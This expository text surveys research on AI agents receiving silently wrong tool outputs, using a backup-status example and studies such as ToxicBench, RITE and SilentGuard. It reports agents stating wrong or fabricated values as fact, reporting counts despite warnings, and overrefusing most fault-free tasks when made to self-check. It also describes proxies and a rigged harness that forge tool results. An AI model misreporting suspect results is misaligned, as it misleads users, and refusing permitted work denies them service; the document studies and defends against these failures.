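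Dai and colleagues state the general point in their scoring rules: "a witness to the saying is not a witness to the said". They also tested a related case, in which they rigged a harness to change failed test results into passes before either the model or the log received them. The proxy's ledger therefore contained the false result too. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system, usually zero for success. The exit codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness changed a failure into a pass, and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

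The exit code helped because it reached the ledger by a route the rigged code didn't control. An exit code wouldn't help with the backup, since the status tool ran successfully and would return zero whichever server it queried.

A second record therefore needs two kinds of independence. Its writer is independent if the harness can't change or forge what it writes. Its label is independent if the writer learns what the data describe from a source that doesn't share the suspected mistake. The four records below all have independent writers:

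| Outside record | Where the name "production" comes from | What it shows for last night | Exposes the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network copy of the request and reply | The agent's request | Complete, 412 GB | No |
| Model supplier's copy of the call | The text the harness sent | Complete, 412 GB | No |
| Another team's status monitor that uses the same configuration file | The faulty file | Complete, 412 GB | No |
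| Storage provider's list of uploads | The account that the production server uses to upload | About 1,930 GB, or no completed upload | Yes |

The first three repeat the error for the same reason that two tubes of blood filled together from the wrong patient match. The network copy would help if it included the replying server's address and the engineer had a reliable list of which address belongs to which server. The address would then provide the independent label. A receipt signed with the staging server's own key would also provide one.

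Zhao's argument about identical records applies here too. In one history, somebody deleted a large archive and production's backup finished at 412 GB. In the other, production's backup failed and the tool queried staging. The harness's log, the network copy and the model supplier's copy are the same in both. Comparing the figure with the previous backup raises a doubt but doesn't settle it, because 412 GB is a surprising size in either history. But the storage provider's list shows a 412 GB upload from production in the first history and no completed upload in the second.

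A shared source of labels can undo most of the benefit of a second record. Suppose each of two records has a wrong label one time in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, both labels are wrong about one time in a million. If half of the errors come from a configuration file that both writers use, both labels are wrong about one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The errors from that file are also the same in both records.

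The storage provider's list would also help with the other three mistakes that could have produced the same receipt. If staging's figure had ended up in production's row, or the tool had returned an old backup, the list would show a different size for last night. If the size column had changed its meaning, the list would reveal this if the backup software uploads a full copy, because the provider would show 1,930 GB. If the software uploads only new data, the provider would also list 412 GB, and the engineer would have to find out what that number measures.

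The provider's list also has weaknesses. If both servers upload through one account, the provider can't tell them apart. If the faulty configuration file also sets the upload folder names, the provider's labels may be wrong. Compression can make the provider's size differ from the database's, and a backup that finishes after midnight may appear under another date. A complete upload also doesn't prove that the database can be restored from it.

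The comparison can also fail if the engineer asks the same agent to fetch the list. If the agent's storage tool looks up "production" in the same configuration file, it may return the list for staging's account. The provider's record would be accurate and independent, but the engineer would still be reading about the wrong server.

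## Testing an answer with further queries, and whether agents act on the result

Where no outside record exists, the agent or the harness can still send more queries to the tool that gave the answer. It can repeat the question, ask for the underlying rows, or ask related questions whose answers should be consistent. Several groups tested this in the autumn of 2026 and found that agents seldom recover from a plausible wrong answer by themselves and often report a number even after a warning that it has failed a check.

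### Agents left to themselves

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) presents ToxicBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A proxy runs the agent's tool correctly, then changes the output before the agent reads it. In the revenue example, the correct output is Store B with $450,000, but the agent sees Store A with $450,000. The table stays correct, so an agent that looks up the rows can find the mistake.

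Agents built with three frameworks and using an OpenAI model on 118 tasks answered 92% to 99% of the questions correctly when the proxy changed nothing. When the proxy was active, their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. This drop understates the effect of a wrong output, because in 14% to 26% of the runs the agent never made a call that the proxy could change.

Swapped names were among the hardest errors for agents to handle. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents that received a swapped name looked up fresh evidence only 21% of the time. In 55% of cases, they gave the wrong name without checking it or noting a problem. Asking whether the amount is plausible doesn't catch a swapped name, because the amount is right. Agents did much better when the proxy exchanged the meanings of two columns, answering 96% of those questions correctly.

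### Asking the same question again

An agent can check an answer and still get it wrong. In 1,572 further runs, Tao and Yin had agents go through each task twice while the proxy could change later outputs as well as the first. In 101 runs, the agent made a relevant check but still gave the wrong answer. Tao and Yin call this "adoption after checking".

Most of these agents probably never saw evidence that could have corrected them, so this isn't necessarily stubbornness. In 78 of the 101 runs, the proxy had changed the result of every relevant check. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but an automatic search found the right answer in that data only once.

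A smaller experiment on three public tables supports this. Agents first received a wrong value in 24 tasks, then had two second attempts at each. When the tool returned correct data the second time, agents that started over succeeded in all 48 attempts, and agents that reviewed their earlier work succeeded in 47. When the tool returned the wrong value again, both groups failed all 48.

Repeating a query therefore helps if the fault has gone away. When the proxy changed only the first output, going through the task twice raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%. But many faults that mislabel tool outputs persist, like the wrong address in the backup example, so two answers can match and both be wrong.

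Dip and colleagues tested repeated requests against faults that recur on every call. Agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs normally and in 74.4% when the harness sent every request twice. Repeating a request can also do harm if the request changes something. On another benchmark, whose tasks include bookings, payments and messages, sending every call twice repeated such actions an average of 2.36 times per run.

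Reaching the data by a different route works better. For 108 of their single-table tasks, Tao and Yin had a script ask for the raw rows instead of the finished answer. It recovered the right answer every time, even with a proxy that kept changing the original output. The script succeeded in only 2 of 11 tasks that combined two tables, because the proxy changed the rows as well. All the checks in the benchmark go back to the same tables, so none could reveal an error in them.

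### Noticing an error and recovering from it

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that take over real e-commerce tasks partway through. In each of 167 cases, a tool has just returned the right value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious error. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72% to 83% of the tasks after a right value, 51% to 56% after an obvious error, and 28% to 40% after a plausible wrong value. The models noticed the wrong value in 21% to 34% of runs.

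In one case, a user had spent a long time reading an article about stocks, and the researchers changed the article's category to pets and cats. The model GLM-5.2 concluded that the user was interested in pets, and it took the lack of finance videos in the user's history as confirmation. It then recommended cat food and cat litter.

The test favored the agents, because querying the original tool again would normally return the right value. Even so, agents that noticed a problem and queried again completed only 66% of their tasks, versus 39% for those that noticed but didn't query again. Some obtained the right data and later replaced it with a guess. Telling three of the models to question every tool result made them query again more often, but raised their success only modestly.

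The reported success rates are probably somewhat too low. In a sample of 100 runs, human raters accepted 89 answers, while the model that scored the benchmark accepted 69. The gap in success rates between right and wrong values is more reliable because the same model scored both. Zhang and colleagues did not test faults that persist when an agent asks again, which would presumably be harder to handle.

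An incomplete answer from a tool can mislead an agent as much as a wrong one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs by four agents. Each agent stated a wrong answer as fact in between 6% and 26% of its runs. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when it refused access. In one run, the agent received half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

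Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, although this agent had correctly added up the rows it received. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once. Telling agents never to make up values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not lower it for partial data. An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to think it is making anything up.

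Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that compares the figures in an answer with the tool outputs. On partial data, it reduced fabrications only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with those rows. Basu's comparison of answers with signed receipts has the same weakness.

### Searches that silently ignore a filter

If agents don't reliably notice wrong answers, the harness can test the answers itself. Dip and colleagues built a system called SilentGuard for this purpose, after surveying how 15 public research APIs respond to mistakes in a request. They sent each one an unfiltered search, a correctly filtered search, and two or three searches with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. Ten of the APIs ignored the misnamed filter, returned the unfiltered count and reported success. These are four of the ten:

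| API | Correct count | Count with the filter misnamed | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 666 | 55,460 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 1,567 | 37,885 | 24 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

Someone who knows the field might question the first figure, but the last looks ordinary. The other five APIs rejected the misnamed filter with an error.

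Two other mistakes produced silent failures. Three APIs dropped a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways. The researchers made the mistakes deliberately, so the survey doesn't measure how often agents send bad requests.

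### The count identity

An invariant is a relation that must hold among the answers of any tool that works correctly. SilentGuard's main invariant is that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that fail it must equal the total number of records.

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples, of which 150 come from tumours, 240 passed a quality check, and 90 are in both groups. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed. The harness then sends two queries of its own, one for the number of tumour samples that did not pass and one for the total number of tumour samples. It checks whether the passed and not-passed counts add up to the total.

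| | API works correctly | API ignores the quality filter | API adds 1 to every count | API ignores the tumour filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, passed | 90 | 150 | 91 | 240 |
| Tumour, did not pass | 60 | 150 | 61 | 160 |
| Sum | 150 | 300 | 152 | 400 |
| All tumour samples | 150 | 150 | 151 | 400 |
| Identity holds? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The harness can find the two errors in the middle columns without being given the right answer. But in the last column, the identity holds even though 240 is wrong. Splitting the samples by quality tests only the quality filter.

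The harness therefore also splits them by the other condition. It asks for samples that passed and aren't from tumours, and for all samples that passed. An API that ignores the tumour filter returns 240 each time, and 240 + 240 is not 240. In general, if a request *F* has conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₖ, and *F*₋ᵢ is the same request without condition *C*ᵢ, then for every *i*

*N*(*F*) + *N*(*F*₋ᵢ and not *C*ᵢ) = *N*(*F*₋ᵢ)

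where *N* is the number of records the API reports. This takes two extra queries per condition. In a test without any model, splitting by the last condition alone exposed 88.0% of the faulty results. Splitting by every condition exposed 97.2% and let no wrong count through, because in the remaining cases the fault hadn't changed the number. If the harness also signs receipts for the extra queries, a reader can repeat the sum later.

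The identity holds only if every record either meets a condition or fails it. If ten of the 60 tumour samples that didn't pass have no recorded quality result, an API may leave them out of both groups. The harness then finds 90 + 50 = 140 instead of 150 and raises a false alarm, although 90 is right. A false alarm can also occur if a live database changes between queries. Dip and colleagues found no false alarms among 49 correct answers from real APIs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

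### Two simpler checks

Unlike the count identity, the value-swap check doesn't require an API that can search for records that do not meet a condition. The harness repeats the request with a different value for one filter, for example 2020 instead of 2019. If the count stays the same, the API has probably ignored the filter. The check exposed 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the surveyed APIs had ignored.

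Two different years can happen to have the same number of records, which would cause a false alarm. The check can also miss an ignored filter if the database gains a record between the two queries, because the count then changes anyway. In one experiment, four wrong answers got through this way.

The parameter check is even simpler: many APIs publish a list of the parameters they accept, and the harness blocks any request that uses a name not on the list. Dip and colleagues tested this on nine real APIs, giving agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Agents gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs without a check and in 21.0% with the parameter check, while correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The full SilentGuard system did no better. The parameter check worked well because the agent could often correct the name and try again after a rejection.

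Most of the remaining errors came from APIs where the filter is part of a longer search phrase, so its name never appears as a parameter. The parameter check also misses a bad value under a valid name. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, using the parameter check alone left every answer wrong. Adding the value-swap check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct, and in the rest the agent replied that it couldn't determine the count.

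### Warning the agent or withholding the number

Dip and colleagues compared ways for a harness to handle a number that has failed a check. They tested seven open models, including Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b, on 36 counting tasks and six kinds of persistent fault.

| What the harness does | Wrong answers under a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
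| Warns the agent that the count failed | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and allows the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone had almost no effect. Permission to abstain made a large difference, but the size varied by model, and one model still gave wrong answers in 59% of runs. Withholding the number worked for all seven models and did not reduce accuracy when the API was working.

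Before withholding a count, SilentGuard repeats the failed request once in case the fault was temporary. If the check fails again, it removes the number from the output and gives the agent the reason. The agent can try another query, but if it still answers with a count that hasn't passed the check, the harness rejects the answer up to twice and then replies in the agent's place that the count cannot be determined.

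Part of the benefit comes from hiding the failed count. In a variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, rising to 24.8% for the worst model. About half of these errors came from the agent trying other queries until one passed and then reporting that count. The count could be accurate for the new query but answer a different question, which is a wrong-scope error.

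Withholding answers also depends on good evidence. In another experiment, a second model judged each count. When it saw only the request and the answer, it had no basis for rejecting a plausible wrong count. The agents' final answers were wrong 71.7% of the time when its verdict was advice, and 70.8% when the harness blocked the counts it rejected. When it also saw the results of the extra queries, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1%, but advice still left 71.2% wrong because the agents usually disregarded it.

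### Why agents report numbers they know are suspect

The agents had registered the warnings. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 in runs without a fault and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the second model flagged a count as suspect based on the extra queries, agents still reported it in 77.4% of runs.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks required a number and the agents had only one. A typical task is to count the records that meet two conditions and reply with the total. Unless an agent is told that "cannot be determined" is acceptable, a doubtful number may seem closer to what the user wants than no number. Dip and colleagues also cite an argument from earlier research that training and scoring both reward guessing.

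The effect of permission fits this explanation, since the same warning became far more effective once agents had another acceptable reply. But permission made no difference without a check to give agents evidence of a fault. In that case, 73.3% of their answers were wrong, even though the prompt told them that tools can return wrong data and allowed them to abstain.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found something similar when a tool returned nothing usable. They put 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old model, and counted a reply as misleading if it stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for withholding one. No replies were misleading when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

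The researchers then required the model to begin each reply by stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Across all kinds of failure, misleading replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The instruction worked because the output was recognizably unusable. It would probably do little for a wrong count, which looks the same as a right one.

More capable models have the same problem to varying degrees. Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of GPT-5.6, which gave wrong answers in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs without protection. The Sol version had the highest rate, but a warning reduced it to 11.3%. The warning did not help the Luna version. Withholding the number reduced the rate to at most 1.4% for all three. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, which may respond to warnings at least as well as Sol did.

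Having the agents run the check themselves was less successful. When the three GPT-5.6 models had to apply the count identity, only 4.5% of their answers under faults were wrong. But they answered 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, compared with 92.1% normally, apparently because they refused most of those tasks.

### The cost of withholding

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Under a fault, 95.8% of runs on the counting tasks ended with "cannot be determined", and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the withheld answers were correct. Suppose an API correctly reports that 90 of 150 tumour samples passed, but ignores "not" in queries. It then also returns 90 for the samples that didn't pass. The two counts don't add up to 150, so the harness withholds the correct count.

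Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur and how much harm a wrong answer does. If a quarter of the runs had a fault, agents using SilentGuard would answer 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of their answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of the tasks, and 24.6% of their answers would be wrong. An engineer who is told that the state of a backup cannot be determined will check it, which is much better than wrongly believing that the backup is complete.

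The harness could instead try to repair the count. A version that recounted by another route gave correct answers in 57.3% of faulty runs and wrong answers in 3.0%. But on six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues devised after finalizing the design, it made 49 wrong repairs and marked them all as verified, so a user could not have told them from the correct ones.

Those six faults were also harder for SilentGuard. In a test of the harness without a model, wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining wrong counts satisfied the identity. An API can make such an error by matching text too loosely. For example, a filter for "lung" might also count samples labeled "lung lining". If 70 of the 150 tumour samples are labeled "lung" and 20 "lung lining", the API reports 90 lung samples and 60 others. These add up to 150, although the correct lung count is 70.

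An API could also be designed to keep its wrong answers consistent. In a test, the check exposed only 2.8% of the wrong answers from an API built to adjust its replies to satisfy the identity. No check that relies entirely on an API's own answers can reliably expose wrong answers made consistent in this way.

Many requests don't involve a count. Dip and colleagues examined 84 operations documented by 13 public APIs and found that all 43 searches and lists allowed some exact check beyond the parameter check, but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single record by its identifier did. Asking for the status of last night's production backup is a single-record lookup.

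### Consistent answers from the wrong server

Even when a count identity applies, it can't show which server answered. Suppose the backup tool can also count how many of the past 30 nightly backups completed:

| | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 28 | 19 |
| Did not complete | 2 | 11 |
| All | 30 | 30 |

The engineer asks about production, but the faulty configuration file sends the query to staging, and the tool returns 28. The harness then queries for the backups that did not complete and for all backups. Both queries also go to staging, and they return 2 and 30. Since 28 + 2 = 30, the identity holds, and the harness releases a count that does not reflect the nine failed production backups.

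The other checks pass too. "Server" and "status" are valid parameter names, and changing the status from "completed" to "failed" changes the count from 28 to 2, so the tool has applied the status filter.

More queries of the same kind won't reveal which server answered. An invariant holds for every tool that works correctly, whatever data it contains. The staging server works correctly, so its answers about its own backups satisfy every invariant the harness could test, and production's answers would too.

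The value-swap check can still expose this mistake if the harness changes the server's name instead of the status. With the faulty line, "production" and "staging" both lead to the staging server, so the tool reports 412 GB under either name. Two different databases are unlikely to have backups of exactly the same size, which suggests that the name made no difference. But the check would miss the mistake if someone had exchanged the two addresses, because each name would lead to a different server and the sizes would differ as expected.

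To detect an exchange, the harness would have to query the server for its serial number and compare it with the production server's serial number, obtained from a source other than the configuration file.
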